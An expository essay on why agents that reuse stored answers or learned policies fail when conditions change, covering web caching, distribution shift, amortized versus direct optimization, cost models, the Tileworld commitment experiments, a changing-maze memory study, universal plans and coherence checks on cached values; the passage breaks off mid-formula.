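# Why agents that reuse stored answers fail when conditions change

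## Stored answers, limited agents and changed conditions

Caching means keeping the result of some work so that it can be reused without repeating the work. The word comes from computing, where a cache is a fast store of results that took effort to produce, but people and animals do something similar when they follow a habit or trust a conclusion reached years ago. Any bounded agent, meaning one whose time, memory or computing power limits how much it can work out before acting, has reason to cache. A stored response is a result that the agent worked out or acquired earlier and now reuses unchanged. It suits the conditions in which the agent stored it, and may no longer suit them once they change.

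### A route and a closed bridge

Suppose a driver works out the quickest way from her home to her office. The old bridge takes 20 minutes and the new one 30, so she settles on the old bridge and stops comparing. In effect, she has stored the answer "old bridge" under the key "home, office". A key is the set of features of a situation that an agent uses to look up a stored response. Tomorrow's trip has the same start and destination, so she can reuse the answer with almost no effort.

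When the city closes the old bridge, the key still matches, but the stored route is wrong. The best route depended on whether the bridge was open, which the driver considered when she compared roads but left out of the key. The right answer is a function $f(x, c)$, where $x$ is the features in the key and $c$ is everything else that matters. She computed $f(x, c_0)$ for the conditions at the time, $c_0$, but stored it under $x$ alone. The stored answer stays correct until $c$ changes enough to change the right answer.

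She could have put more into the key, but every useful key leaves something out. A key that listed the state of every road in the city would hardly ever match twice, and she would be back to comparing routes each morning.

Engineers who build caches plan for this. Web browsers, and machines between them and the servers, keep copies of pages. *HTTP Caching* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke), the internet standard for such copies, defines the key as at least the page's address and the type of request. Other rules make up for what the key omits. Each copy has a lifetime, and once it runs out the cache normally checks with the original server whether the copy is still good. A server can also name other features of a request that must match. Some requests that change things on the server trigger invalidation, which means marking a stored response as unusable once something it depends on has changed.

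In the standard, a copy is "stale" once it has outlived its lifetime, whether or not the page has changed. If a copy has a one-hour lifetime and the page changes after ten minutes, the copy is wrong but still counts as fresh for another fifty. This rule is sensible for a machine that cannot watch the original page, but a copy's age is only a rough guide to whether it is wrong. For studying agents, a better definition is that a stored response is stale if it was right when stored and is wrong now because something it depended on has changed.

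### Four ways to go wrong

A machine can have a stale entry too, much like the driver at the closed bridge. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains an agent to cross a grid of cells to a goal, then places obstacles in four cells that lie across the best path it learned. In another layout, a gate that stood open throughout training stays closed until the third time step of the test. In either grid, an agent that keeps following its learned path runs into an obstruction that was absent during training.

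A false match is the use of a stored response in a situation that resembles the original but needs a different answer. One commenter on Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Cached Thoughts* (2007) describes leaving work meaning to stop at the grocery store, driving the usual route on autopilot, and remembering the errand on arriving home. False matches also occur in web caches. If a site offers a page in English and French but doesn't list language among the features that must match, a French reader can receive the English copy stored for an earlier visitor.

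Both failures come from an input missing from the key, so they are easy to confuse. We can tell them apart by checking whether the stored response would still work today in the original kind of situation. The usual route home still works on any evening without an errand, but the route over the closed bridge no longer works on any evening. Invalidation should therefore remove the bridge route. The route home is still worth keeping, so the commenter instead needs a finer key that includes the day's errands.

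Some stored answers are wrong from the start, so they fail even when conditions don't change. A child who memorizes seven times eight as 54 will keep getting it wrong. Similarly, if an attacker gets a forged page into a web cache, the cache serves it to everyone who requests that page.

Finally, an agent may have no stored answer and no way to work one out. This happens to a web cache when it receives a request for a page it has never stored and cannot reach the original server. Recomputing more often would not help, because no stored response caused the failure. Change still makes the problem more common, because it creates situations that nobody has met before.

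### Brittleness and plain ignorance

An agent may do badly after a change because it lacked the information it needed, rather than because it relied on stored answers. Brittleness is therefore best defined as a large loss of performance after a change that an agent with the same information could have handled by working the answer out afresh. If $V$ is performance after the change and $I$ is the information the agent has, the measure of brittleness is $V_{\text{fresh}}(I) - V_{\text{stored}}(I)$.

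Take the driver again, and say that going to the closed bridge and doubling back costs her 45 minutes in all. If she heard about the closure on the radio and drove there anyway, she spent 45 minutes where a fresh comparison would have given 30, and the 15-minute difference is brittleness. If nobody had announced the closure, a driver who compared routes afresh that morning would also have chosen the old bridge and also have spent 45 minutes. The same 15 minutes are then the price of ignorance. (The further ten minutes between the old 20 and the new 30 are the price of the closure, and no way of thinking gets them back.)

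In an awkward middle case, she never heard the news but could have checked the traffic report in a few seconds. On a strict reading, she was ignorant. But one complaint against stored responses is that they stop agents from looking, so it seems fairer to give the comparison agent the same chance to check and to count the time it spends checking. Recomputing also takes time and effort, and whether a bounded agent should do it is a question for cost models. Under this definition, experimenters can count a failure as brittleness only if they can show that the agent could have learned of the change.

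### Distribution shift

Machine-learning researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the conditions in which an agent learned and those in which it acts. In the simplest case, the agent learned from pairs of inputs and correct outputs drawn from one probability distribution and now encounters pairs drawn from another.

Changes to an agent's inputs, the consequences of its actions, and its goal affect its stored answers in different ways. When the driver moves house or new road signs replace the old ones, her inputs change. This mostly produces missing entries and false matches, while the stored routes for old trips stay as good as they were. When the bridge closes, the consequences of her actions change, and only the routes that cross it become out of date. If she stops caring about time and wants to save fuel, her goal changes, which can make the whole store of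 routes unsuitable at once, even though the roads are the same.

Research on reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, divides these changes more finely. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) splits a single step of interaction into five parts that can each change separately: the state in which the agent starts, what it observes, how its chosen action is carried out, what happens next, and what reward follows. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library for testing such agents, has a similar list of observation, action, dynamics and reward, and adds the delay between an agent's decision and its action taking effect. Starting states and observations belong with inputs, reward with goals, and the rest with consequences.

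Wibowo and colleagues looked at published benchmarks and tested three standard learning algorithms in small grid worlds. They found that the ranking of methods depended on which part had changed, and no method was best throughout. An agent that copes with odd lighting may still fail when the reward changes, so anyone who calls a system "robust to distribution shift" should say which shift. Wibowo and colleagues also separate changes that happen between training and use from changes that happen while the agent is at work. They add that the data an agent meets can differ from its training data even when the world hasn't changed, because its own new behaviour takes it into situations where it has little experience.

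The missing input corresponds to what *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls a "context", a parameter that fixes a task's starting states, dynamics and reward. This is the $c$ of the bridge example. If the agent can observe the context, it can in principle adjust its response to match. If the context is hidden, the agent has to infer it from what happens, and until it has done so even a perfect reasoner may choose wrongly.

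### "Cached Thoughts"

Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, brought the idea to a wide readership by applying it to human opinion. He argues from the slowness of neurons, most of which fire 10 to 20 times a second and none much above 200. A rule of thumb in neuroscience is that any mental operation has to finish within about a hundred sequential steps. A programmer who had to get real-time behaviour out of a hundred billion processors that slow would store results and look them up wherever possible. He therefore calls it "a good guess" that most human cognition consists of cache lookups.

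The conclusion is a guess about design, with no measurement behind it, and the speed limit only partly supports it. A maximum of a hundred steps in sequence tightly restricts the depth of a computation, but not how much the brain does in parallel. One commenter points to the class of problems that computer scientists call NC, which a machine with enough processors can solve in very few steps by computing the answers rather than looking them up. Another suggests that the brain may rebuild answers from a compressed form, much as a program unpacks a file, and so may hold no exact copy to look up. The argument does suggest that long chains of fresh reasoning are slow for a brain, and an agent that reasons slowly will rely on earlier results in some form.

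The essay's main illustration is a story about a man whose neighbour once remarked that the best way to remove a chimney is to knock out the fireplace, wait for the bricks to drop a level, knock those out, and repeat. Years later, when the man wanted to remove his own chimney, he remembered the remark and followed it, with bad results. Yudkowsky suspects that the man would have examined the plan more critically if he had thought of it himself. Yudkowsky says he could not find the story again, so it can illustrate the point but is not evidence for it.

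The neighbour's advice about the chimney was bad from the start, and no conditions had changed. Some of the essay's readers therefore object that a computer's cache holds results that somebody computed at least once, so its typical fault is to be out of date. They argue that when people store claims they merely heard, this resembles the forged page more than the ordinary working of a cache.

The objection is right that the essay mixes two faults. They need different fixes, because watching for change will never catch advice that was bad from the start. But the contrast between people and machines seems overstated. A web cache does not compute the pages it stores either. It gets them from a server, relies on that server as the authority on its own pages, and can check with it again. The man with the chimney had a poor source and no habit of checking. *Cached Thoughts*, the wiki entry on the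 term at LessWrong, the forum where the essay appears, avoids the issue by counting any idea or belief that a person formed in the past and has not re-evaluated since.

Other readers objected that nobody can recompute everything, so the essay's closing advice to think can apply to only a small fraction of anyone's beliefs. Yudkowsky had already conceded that no one could work out even the wisdom of a hunter-gatherer tribe from scratch in one lifetime. One commenter proposed dividing the work. If a hundred people each rework ten different beliefs and one result in a hundred changes, the group has checked a thousand beliefs and needs to share only ten corrections. A more conservative reader replied that slow brains had better trust ideas that have stood the test of time, and another added that an idea's survival is itself evidence, which nobody recovers by repeating the original reasoning.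 That is a fair point when conditions are stable, but survival is evidence about the conditions in which the idea survived, and it is weaker evidence once those conditions no longer hold.

### Direct and amortized optimization

Talk of caches suggests a filing cabinet with one answer per drawer, and a trained neural network contains nothing of the kind. A distinction drawn by the AI researcher Beren Millidge fits such systems better. Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, calls optimization direct when the agent compares options at the moment of choice, as a chess program does when it searches through possible continuations. Amortized optimization means learning in advance a function that maps situations to answers, so that each later choice is cheap. (To amortize a cost is to spread it over many uses.)

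One of the post's commenters suggested a tidier notation than the original, and with slight changes it runs as follows. For a situation $x$, a direct optimizer finds

$$y = \arg\min_{y'} L(x, y')$$

anew each time, where $L$ measures how bad an option is. An amortized optimizer takes a collection $D$ of situations with good answers $y^*$, finds the settings

$$\hat\phi = \arg\min_{\phi}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x, y^*) \sim D}\,[\,\ell(y^*, f_\phi(x))\,]$$

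once, where $\ell$ measures the error of the learned function $f$, and from then on simply outputs $f_{\hat\phi}(x)$. If the bridge closes, $L$ changes, and a direct optimizer that has the news gives a different answer on the very next trip. The function $f_{\hat\phi}$ does not consult $L$ at all. It carries on as before until somebody retrains it, unless its inputs happen to show the closure and its training happened to teach it what closures mean.

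The division corresponds closely to an older one in reinforcement learning between model-based agents, which use a model to predict what their actions will lead to, and model-free agents, which choose by stored values or action tendencies. Millidge argues that people do both, acting automatically in familiar tasks and planning when a problem is new and matters to them. Many strong game-playing programs also combine the two. In AlphaGo, for example, a learned network proposes promising moves and a search examines them. Direct optimization can also rely on outdated information, because the planner's model was learned earlier. A driver who plans with last year's map may still choose a route over the closed bridge.

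Millidge writes that an amortized agent's abilities outside its training conditions depend entirely on how well its learned function generalizes. More computing power lets a direct optimizer search further and depart arbitrarily far from anything it did before, but it brings an amortized one closer to the answers implied by its training data. He infers that an amortized agent's behaviour under new conditions will stay near its earlier behaviour and that researchers could characterize that behaviour before release, which would make such agents safer.

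The claim about generalization follows almost from the definition. The inference about predictability is much weaker. One commenter on Millidge's post objects that the measured regularities, in which error falls smoothly as models grow, hold for data like the training data, and that nobody can list all the ways new conditions might differ. Other commenters doubt that trained networks are purely amortized, since training might produce something like a search inside the network. Millidge allowed for this but thought such a search was unlikely to be powerful in the networks of the time. He also granted that a language model that writes out its reasoning before answering does a basic form of direct optimization, because each step it writes becomes input to the next.

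The word "cached" can mislead when applied to a trained network that amortizes, because the network computes each output instead of retrieving a record. It can therefore give correct answers in situations absent from its training, which a table of stored answers cannot do. A web cache that holds no copy of a page registers a miss and sends the request to the server, but a network returns some output for every input, so an outside observer cannot tell a missing entry from a false match. There is also no single entry to delete when a fact changes, because the same weights produce many answers. "Stored response" still applies to a trained network in the sense that the heavy computation happened earlier and the agent reuses the result. The key is then whatever features of the input the learned function responds to, and these may not be the ones its designers intended.

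*Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) provides some evidence on how well amortized answers transfer. Researchers trained language models to identify a hidden item by asking informative questions. A model trained to ask each question immediately improved on the kind of item it had practised with, but its gains carried over unevenly. It did better than the untrained model on celebrities and countries but worse on plants. A model trained to reason before each question solved the most items in every category. Reasoning alone did not account for this advantage, because the untrained model solved fewer items in every category when it reasoned before asking than when it did not.

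## When reuse pays: cost models and simulated agents

Whether reusing a stored answer is worth the risk that it is out of date depends on how hard the answer is to work out again, how much harm a wrong answer would do, and how quickly conditions change. An example with invented numbers shows how these factors trade off.

### The price of an old answer

Suppose an agent must act once per step. It loses 8 units each time it works out the best action, 4 units each time it acts on a stale answer, and nothing when it acts on a good answer. At each step the world changes with probability $p$, and any change makes the stored answer wrong until the agent recomputes.

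An agent that recomputes at every step is never wrong, and pays 8 a step for it. If it recomputes only every 20 steps, thinking costs it 8/20, or 0.4 a step. The chance that an answer is still good $k$ steps after the agent worked it out is $(1-p)^k$. Averaging this over the 20 steps gives the share of steps on which the answer is good, and the total cost per step comes to

$$\frac{8}{20} + 4\left(1 - \frac{1-(1-p)^{20}}{20p}\right).$$

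This is about 0.76 when $p = 0.01$ and 2.64 when $p = 0.1$, so the cost of reuse is about a tenth that of constant recomputation in the slow world and about a third in the faster one. Twenty steps is close to the best interval for the slow world. In the faster world the best interval is 8 steps, which lowers the cost to 2.15.

Once $p$ reaches 0.5, no recomputing schedule does better than keeping a stale answer forever, which loses 4 units per step. A fresh answer lasts $1/p$ steps on average and saves 4 units on each, so it saves $4/p$ units in total. At $p = 0.5$ that only equals the 8 units that recomputing takes, and at higher $p$ it is less.

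The agent can instead use a perfect check, which costs 0.1 a step and reveals whether anything relevant has changed. It then recomputes only after a change, so its cost per step is $0.1 + 8p$, which is 0.18 in the slow world and 0.90 in the faster one. Both costs are much lower than with any timer.

The example leaves out that real costs vary, that changes come in bursts, that many changes don't matter, and that the world keeps changing while the agent thinks. Most importantly, it assumes that the agent knows what to check. The driver can check the bridge each morning only if she knows that her route depends on it.

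Suppose instead that the check misses a fraction $m$ of the changes, and that the agent discovers these only when it detects a later change and recomputes. In the long run its answer is then stale on a fraction $m$ of steps, however rarely the world changes, and its cost is $0.1 + 8(1-m)p + 4m$. If the check misses one change in five, this agent does worse in the slow world than one that uses a timer and no check.

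| Policy | Cost per step at $p = 0.01$ | Cost per step at $p = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute every step | 8 | 8 |
| Never recompute (after the first change) | 4 | 4 |
| Recompute every 20 steps | 0.76 | 2.64 |
| Check that misses one change in five | 0.96 | 1.54 |
| Perfect check | 0.18 | 0.90 |

Expiring stored answers on a timer is wasteful, but it works without knowing what an answer depends on. That is a good reason for web caches to have lifetimes as well as invalidation rules. Designers of AI agents that keep memories also have to decide what should make an entry unusable.

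### Plans as stored decisions

A plan is a stored decision about what to do, and people often keep to one without asking each minute whether it is still the best. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, argued that a bounded agent is right to do this. Decision theory pictures an agent that picks the option with the highest expected value. An agent with unlimited computing power could do this afresh at every instant. For a real agent the calculation takes time, and the longer it takes, the likelier it is that the world will change in a way that undermines the assumptions behind it. (Storing a response to every possible situation in advance would avoid the delay, but the table soon outgrows any memory.)

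On their account, adopting a plan saves thought in two ways. It gives the agent a specific problem to solve, so someone who has decided to attend a meeting only has to work out how to get there. It also rules out conflicting options, so the agent doesn't have to weigh them. Plans can do this only if they are fairly stable. They should also be partial, because details about the future are often not worth working out early, and because a change in conditions can then invalidate less of the plan. For example, someone can decide to buy a book and leave open whether to pay by cash or card.

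An agent that never reconsidered would keep driving to the closed bridge. Bratman and his co-authors therefore added an override to the filter that screens out conflicting options. Certain problems or opportunities trigger it, and the agent then weighs the new option against the plan. If the override is too sensitive, the plan saves little thought, and if it isn't sensitive enough, the agent misses changes that matter. A designer can judge an override by asking what full deliberation would have concluded. The agent may deliberate and keep its plan, which wastes the thinking, or it may carry on when deliberation would have changed its mind. Even a justified change of plan may not be worth the time spent deliberating, because the agent could have used that time for something else.

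How sensitive the override should be depends on the environment, and the 1988 paper leaves the question open. Experimenters began studying it in simulation soon afterwards.

### Bold and cautious agents in the Tileworld

Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette built a simulated world, described in *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990), in which a robot moves around a grid, avoids obstacles, and scores points by pushing tiles into holes. Objects appear and vanish while it works. The experimenter sets how fast this happens and how the robot divides its time between thinking and acting.

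Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simpler version without the tiles, in which the agent scores by reaching holes. Each hole appears at a random place, is worth a number of points, and disappears after a while if the agent hasn't reached it. The agent chooses a hole, plans a path to it and follows the path one cell at a time. Planning takes a set amount of time, during which holes continue to appear and disappear. Kinny and Georgeff varied this planning time and the rate of world change, which is how fast the world changes relative to the agent. They measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the highest score possible.

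They compared agents that differed in how long they kept to a plan. A "bold" agent finishes its current plan before making another, a "cautious" one replans after every step, and others fall in between. When planning was slow, the bold agents won, because a cautious agent spends most of its time planning while holes disappear around it. Their advantage shrank as planning took less time and the world changed faster. Then a bold agent often walks all the way to a hole that has already gone and ignores new ones that open beside its path, while a cautious agent notices both and loses little time by replanning.

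Kinny and Georgeff then had the bold agent replan when its target disappeared. This agent beat the more cautious ones at every rate of change they tested. The trigger resembles the check in the cost example. Most events on the grid don't affect whether a plan will work, but losing the target always ruins it. The agent can detect that loss at once, so it gets most of the benefit of caution by watching for a single event. However, the experimenters knew which event mattered because they had designed the world.

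In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack later repeated and extended these experiments in a richer Tileworld. The agent needed fuel, could carry several tiles but burned fuel faster when it did, earned more for tiles whose shape matched the hole, and had stockpiles to build as well as holes to fill. These additions gave it more to deliberate about. Pollack tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs of 80,000 time steps for each combination. The least committed agent stopped to weigh every change it perceived, and the most committed one seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan.

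More committed agents tended to do better, up to a point where extra commitment made no further difference. As the world changed faster, the gap between the most and least committed agents grew, peaked and then narrowed, but the least committed never did better. The gap was statistically significant at every rate of change except the slowest and the fastest. In the slowest world, scores varied widely because the agent could sometimes finish every task. In the fastest world, both agents failed at almost all their tasks.

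Pollack explains the advantage's rise and fall by two effects that both grow with the rate of change. In a faster world, the agent has more options and less time to think about them, so ignoring most of them helps more. But it also completes a smaller share of its tasks, so it loses more by ignoring a good opportunity. The benefit grows faster than the loss at moderate speeds, but the loss catches up at high speeds. The size of the advantage, and perhaps its sign, should then depend on how long thinking takes. Even her most committed agent was not quite bold, since a sufficiently important option could still override its plan.

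### When to think again

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed a general rule for this choice in 1991. They treated a computation as an action like any other, with a cost and an expected benefit. Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, set out the rule and applied it to the Tileworld. At any moment the agent has a default action $a_{\text{def}}$, the one it would take if it stopped thinking now. A computation $d$ might lead it to a different action $a_d$. The value of the computation is

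$$V(d) = \mathbb{E}\left[U(a_d) - U(a_{\text{def}})\right] - C(d),$$

where $U$ is how good an action's result is and $C(d)$ is the cost of the time that the computation takes. As long as some computation has a positive value, the agent performs the one with the highest value. Otherwise it acts.

Under this rule, a computation has no benefit if it leaves the choice of action unchanged. Suppose comparing routes takes the driver two minutes and saves her 15 if the old bridge is closed. On an ordinary morning she thinks the chance of a closure is one in a hundred, so comparing routes would save her only nine seconds on average, and she should just drive. If she passes a sign about roadworks and raises her estimate to one in two, the average saving is seven and a half minutes, and she should stop and compare routes.

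When an agent decides whether to recompute, it should count the benefit from every later use of the new answer. In the cost example, recomputing costs 8 and can save at most 4 on the next step, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would never recompute. The agent should also compare recomputing now with recomputing slightly later. In the slow world, the best timer waits 21 steps because that is when the expected loss from using the old answer for one more step first exceeds the policy's average cost per step.

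Working out the value of every possible computation is itself a large computation. Russell and Wefald therefore proposed that the agent consider one computation at a time and value each as if the agent would act immediately afterwards. These shortcuts make the rule usable, but they can undervalue a series of computations whose first steps are useful only when combined with later ones.

Schut and Wooldridge simplified further by allowing only one computation, which was to reconsider the current target. Their agent moved on a grid of 20 by 20 cells and could see all of it. It knew how fast holes appeared on average, though not when or where the next one would come. It carried on towards its target if

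$$\text{distance to target} < \frac{\text{average distance to a cell}}{\text{expected number of new holes since it last deliberated}}$$

and otherwise it stopped to choose again. The right-hand side is a rough guess at how near the closest new hole might be. If the average distance is 10 and the agent expects that two holes have appeared, it guesses 5. It then keeps going towards a target 4 cells away but reconsiders one that is 7 cells away.

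They compared this adaptive agent with a bold and a cautious one when planning took 0, 1, 2 or 4 time steps. When planning took no time, the adaptive agent did best at every rate of change. The bold agent beat the cautious one in slow worlds and lost to it in faster ones. This differs from Pollack's finding that commitment never hurts, and the likeliest reason is that thinking was free. (Why the bold agent should win anywhere under free planning is less clear. Schut and Wooldridge appeal to the intuition that an agent should keep to its plan when little is changing, but a cautious agent that thinks for free can keep to its plan too.)

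As planning became slower, the cautious agent's performance fell most, and the adaptive agent's lead over the bold one almost disappeared, though the adaptive agent still moved far less for a similar score. The adaptive agent also reconsidered more often, which is the opposite of what the cost example recommends. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more happens in the world during a long planning period, so replanning soon becomes more attractive. It seems at least as likely that the agent had no reason to reconsider less, because the Tileworld test above leaves out the penalty for thinking time that their general formula includes.

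The adaptive agent decides by estimating how much has probably changed. Manuela Veloso, Pollack and Michael Cox published an alternative in 1998. In their method, the agent watches the particular features its plan depends on and replans when one of them changes. This is the closest practical method to the perfect check. Schut and Wooldridge object that the right features to watch differ from one task to the next, so somebody has to work them out each time.

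More recently, the philosopher Fabrizio Cariani pointed out in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that a check on whether to deliberate makes sense only if it takes less computation than deliberating. Such a check can predict the outcome of deliberation only imperfectly, since one that was always right would make deliberation unnecessary. This limits how far the cost example applies. A perfect check may exist for a simple dependency such as an open bridge, but for a complicated decision, any check that takes less computation than deliberating will sometimes raise false alarms or miss something.

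Cariani finds earlier rules for reconsidering plans either too closely tied to one task or too demanding to compute. He proposes that an agent reconsider whenever an option that conflicts with its plan is valuable enough on some dimension the agent can assess with almost no effort. Suppose someone who lives in Washington has booked a trip to New York to see a musical, and a favourite musician then announces a Washington concert. The musician's name alone is enough to make them reconsider the trip, before they think about refunds or train tickets. The rule seems well suited to spotting opportunities. As stated, it helps less when a plan has stopped working unnoticed, because such a failure need not bring any attractive alternative to mind.

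### Remembering a maze that changes

The Tileworld agents could see where the holes were, so they had little use for memory. *When Remembering and Planning Are Worth It* (Madani, Burns and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that sees only the four cells next to it. Every day it starts at the centre of a grid and has to find food in a corner, moving around barriers that fill up to 30% of the cells. Some of the barriers move overnight. The agent estimates its position by counting its moves, but each move has a small chance of taking it to the wrong place, so the estimate drifts.

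The reactive agent in the study stores nothing about the maze. It senses, as if by smell, which moves bring it closer to the food. When barriers block those moves, it wanders at random for a while, avoiding steps straight back, and then tries again. Another agent stores an answer by remembering which way it last went from each cell on the previous day, and it goes that way again. The most elaborate agent remembers what it saw in each cell on recent days, builds a map from these memories and plans a path, replanning whenever it meets an unexpected barrier. When the remembered path or the map doesn't help, both agents with long-term memory explore the cells they have visited least that day.

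Madani and colleagues ran each agent for 20 days in each of 50 mazes of 15 by 15 cells. Each night a tenth of the barriers moved, and 2% of moves went astray.

| Agent | Mean steps to food | Steps on a typical day (median) | Steps on the worst day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smell, then random wandering | 200 | 37 | 3,300 |
| Smell, then least-visited cells | 99 | 33 | 1,800 |
| Yesterday's path, then least-visited cells | 209 | 155 | 1,700 |
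| Map and planning, then least-visited cells | 80 | 35 | 1,700 |
| Full knowledge of the maze | 15.5 | 14 | 51 |

The planner needed 80 steps on average, or about 50 without the first day's search for the food, against 200 for the reactive agent. On a typical day the two did equally well. The planner's advantage came from not getting trapped behind barriers, as the reactive agent did on some days. Part of it also came from exploring better, since the smelling agent halved its average when it explored the least-visited cells instead of wandering at random.

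The agent that repeated the previous day's path did well only when nothing changed. With fixed barriers and no stray moves, it averaged 39 steps, compared with 70 for the agent that combined smell with exploring the least-visited cells. With moderate change and noise, it needed 209 steps, while the smell-and-exploration agent needed 99. The planner went from 18 steps to 80. A remembered path fails as a whole when something blocks any part of it, whereas a moved barrier spoils only one entry in the planner's map, and the planner can work out a new path from the rest.

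The planner also learned how reliable its memories were. It tracked how often a barrier was still there one day after being seen, two days after, and so on. When a tenth of the barriers moved each night, its estimate for one-day-old memories settled near the correct 90%, with a fair amount of scatter. In effect, the planner measured how quickly its memories went stale, whereas a web cache relies on a lifetime that someone sets.

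The planner's lead grew in larger mazes with more barriers, where the reactive agent took more than 30 times as many steps when no moves went astray. As stray moves became more common, the lead shrank, and eventually the reactive agent won, especially in large mazes. The planner files what it sees under its estimated position, so when the estimate drifts, it stores and looks up memories under the wrong cell. When 2% of moves went astray, its memory held five or six possible places for food that had never moved. The reactive agent doesn't need to estimate its position, and Madani and colleagues gave it a sense of smell that never erred, so the point at which it overtakes the planner depends partly on that advantage.

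How much memory helped depended on how the food moved. When the food alternated between two corners, a planner that remembered only the previous day needed 178 steps, slightly more than the reactive agent's 160 or so, because its one memory was always of the wrong corner. With two days of memory, it needed 28 steps. When the food appeared at random in any of four corners, five days of memory brought the average only to 159, about the same as with no memory, and ten days brought it to 129.

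In another test, the planner stopped updating its memory after the tenth day, by which time its performance had levelled off. Its performance then got worse, because the updates had been keeping it steady by correcting the map as the barriers moved.

Madani and colleagues also tried a standard model-free neural-network learner, which stores its answers in the network's weights. In an empty, unchanging grid, it averaged 80 steps over the first 20 days and came down to about 20 steps only over 200 days. With barriers in a tenth of the cells, its learning became unstable, and on some days it needed tens of thousands of steps. They tried only a few settings, so this is weak evidence about such learners, but it illustrates how slowly an agent replaces a stored response when each correction has to spread back from the reward cell by cell.

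All these figures count steps but not the effort of thinking. In the main comparison, the planner made about five or six plans on a typical day and saved an average of 120 steps a day over the reactive agent. Very roughly, it would keep this average advantage if making a plan took less effort than about 20 steps. On a typical day, however, the two agents were only two steps apart, so counting almost any effort for planning would put the reactive agent ahead.

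## What theorems say about stored responses under distribution shift

An agent could avoid both the effort of planning and the risk of a stale answer if it stored a separate response for every situation it might meet, including changed conditions. Marcel Schoppers proposed this design in 1987 for robots in unpredictable surroundings and called the complete table a universal plan.

### A response for every situation

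In Schoppers's example, a robot stacks blocks while a baby sometimes knocks them over or moves them. A stored sequence of moves fails as soon as the baby interferes. With a universal plan, the robot looks at where the blocks are now, finds that arrangement in its table and takes the action listed there.

Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning* (1989), objected that the table would be impossibly large. He defined a universal plan as any function from situations to actions that the agent can perform immediately, so "stop and think" cannot be an entry. If the agent's sensors report $n$ independent yes-or-no features, the table needs $2^n$ entries. Thirty features require about 1.07 billion entries, and each additional feature doubles the number.

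Ginsberg showed by counting that, for most universal plans, no small circuit can compute the entries in the table. Suppose the only decision is whether to act. Thirty binary features give $2^{30} = 1{,}073{,}741{,}824$ situations, each of which can have either answer, so there are $2^{1{,}073{,}741{,}824}$ different plans. By his formula, there are fewer than $2^{44{,}000{,}000}$ ways to wire a million logic gates into a circuit, so circuits of that size cover almost none of the plans. The number of gates a typical plan needs grows roughly as fast as the table.

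He also doubted that anyone could list the relevant features. Suppose the baby keeps moving the first block while the robot fetches the second. A person would soon try something new, such as carrying both blocks together or locking the baby in the bathroom. The choice might depend on whose baby it is. A table keyed to the positions of the blocks can't account for the baby's repeated interference or whose baby it is.

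Ginsberg did not object to storing responses for likely contingencies, or even for vaguely likely ones. But when something else happens, the agent has to make a new plan or remain bound by the limits its designers built in.

### What compression depends on

*AI Magazine* Vol. 10 No. 4 (1989) published two replies alongside Ginsberg's article. *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (Jonsson and Backstrom, 1996) summarizes Schoppers's reply, *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, as arguing that planning problems have structure, which a designer can exploit to make universal plans small. David Chapman's reply, *Penguins Can Make Cake*, described a program that efficiently solves a problem Ginsberg had thought infeasible, stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake".

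The counting argument can't rule this out, because it concerns the typical plan among all conceivable ones, and a robot needs only one particular plan. For example, anyone who knows long multiplication can multiply numbers of any length without having memorized each product.

How well the reply holds up when conditions change depends on the kind of regularity the compression uses. Suppose the driver from the earlier examples lives in a city with 30 roads, each open or closed. If only the five river crossings ever close, she can store 32 routes instead of about a billion. Then a flood closes some low-lying roads. She still finds a route for every morning, but nothing in the table shows that the route may be under water. Her table was short because it relied on a fact about which situations occur, and distribution shift often changes such facts. Long multiplication relies instead on how the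 answer depends on the inputs, so it works for any numbers.

Ginsberg made a related point about Nils Nilsson's earlier solution to the fruitcake problem. Nilsson gave his system special sensors that detected how much of the word was already in place and which block had to move first. These sensors make the plan short, but much of the work goes into choosing them, and a sensor that measures progress towards "fruitcake" doesn't help a robot that now has to spell a different word.

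Jonsson and Backstrom asked whether a universal plan could always reach the goal when the goal is reachable, with a size and running time that grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They proved that for some families of problems no such plan exists, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. The conjecture is that the "polynomial hierarchy", a series of increasingly hard classes of problems, does not collapse to one of its lower levels. The result holds even if actions never undo one another's effects and each has at most two preconditions. It also covers every method of compressing the plan, including methods not yet invented.

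The task becomes easy if the designer gives up either requirement. A complete table, arranged as a tree of yes-or-no questions, is quick to consult but enormous. A planner that works out the shortest plan at every step and outputs only its first move is small but can be very slow. The theorem implies that no compromise between the table's pure storage and the planner's pure recomputation will be both small and fast for every problem.

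Their proof also shows a danger in recomputing, because it requires the planner to find the *shortest* plan each time. Suppose a robot has to open a door, but its planner always adds an unnecessary first step: turning a lamp off if it's on, or on if it's off. Either plan would open the door if the robot stored it and kept to it, but a robot that replans after every step will switch the lamp on and off forever.

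### Checking a table against itself

If recomputing its whole table would take too long, an agent might still look for signs that part of it is wrong. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (John Wentworth, 2024) describes such a check, using Fibonacci numbers as an example. Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it, so three successive entries can be enough to reveal an error. If a program has stored 3, 5 and 11 as successive Fibonacci numbers, at least one of them must be wrong, because 3 and 5 make 8.

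The same kind of check works on a table of values, which records how good each situation is for reaching a goal. In Wentworth's example, a player holds a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns to change it. On each turn the player can

- double the number if it is divisible by 5, and otherwise leave it alone;
- add 2;
- subtract 1;
- halve the number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1.

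A move that would take the number out of range does nothing. Only the final number earns a score. The value $V(n,t)$ of holding the number $n$ at time $t$ is the best score that the player can still reach, so

$$V(n,t) = \max_{f} V(f(n),\, t+1), \qquad V(n,T) = u(n),$$

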